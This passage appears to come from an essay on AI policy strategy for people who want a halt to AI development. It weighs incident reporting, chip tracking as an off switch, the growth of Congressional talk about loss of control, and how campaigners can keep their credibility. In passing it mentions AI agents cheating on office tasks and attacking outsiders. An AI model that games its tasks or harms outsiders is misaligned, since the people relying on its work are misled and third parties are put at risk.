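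After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, scientists could still measure the damage to the ozone layer, and industry was developing substitutes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved nuclear tests underground, where the public couldn't see them. If that difference mattered, people who want a halt should welcome rules that expose problems, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and rules that help build an off switch, such as the tracking of chips. They should be more wary of official safety certificates, which could reassure the public about systems that nobody knows how to assess.

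There is some sign that politicians can learn gradually. The same essay counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and estimates that the number doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, a majority of the 535 members would have discussed them within about 15 more months, though such trends usually flatten out. The essay places these discussions at the lower levels of its scale, and discussing a danger is a much smaller step than voting for a halt.

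Supporting enforcement could still be awkward for MIRI. If a law made every company copy the best one, AI agents would probably cheat less and attack fewer outsiders, and many people would take this as proof that alignment was getting solved. Even if they were wrong, MIRI could lose the credibility that Wei Dai worried about.

Campaigners could protect their credibility by saying in advance which results would change their minds and which wouldn't. For example, a fall in cheating by AI models on office tasks would be weak evidence about superintelligence, and campaigners will be more convincing if they say so before it happens. Good news would hurt them less if they argue, as Irving does, that nobody knows how hard the problem is than if they are confident that it will take generations to solve.
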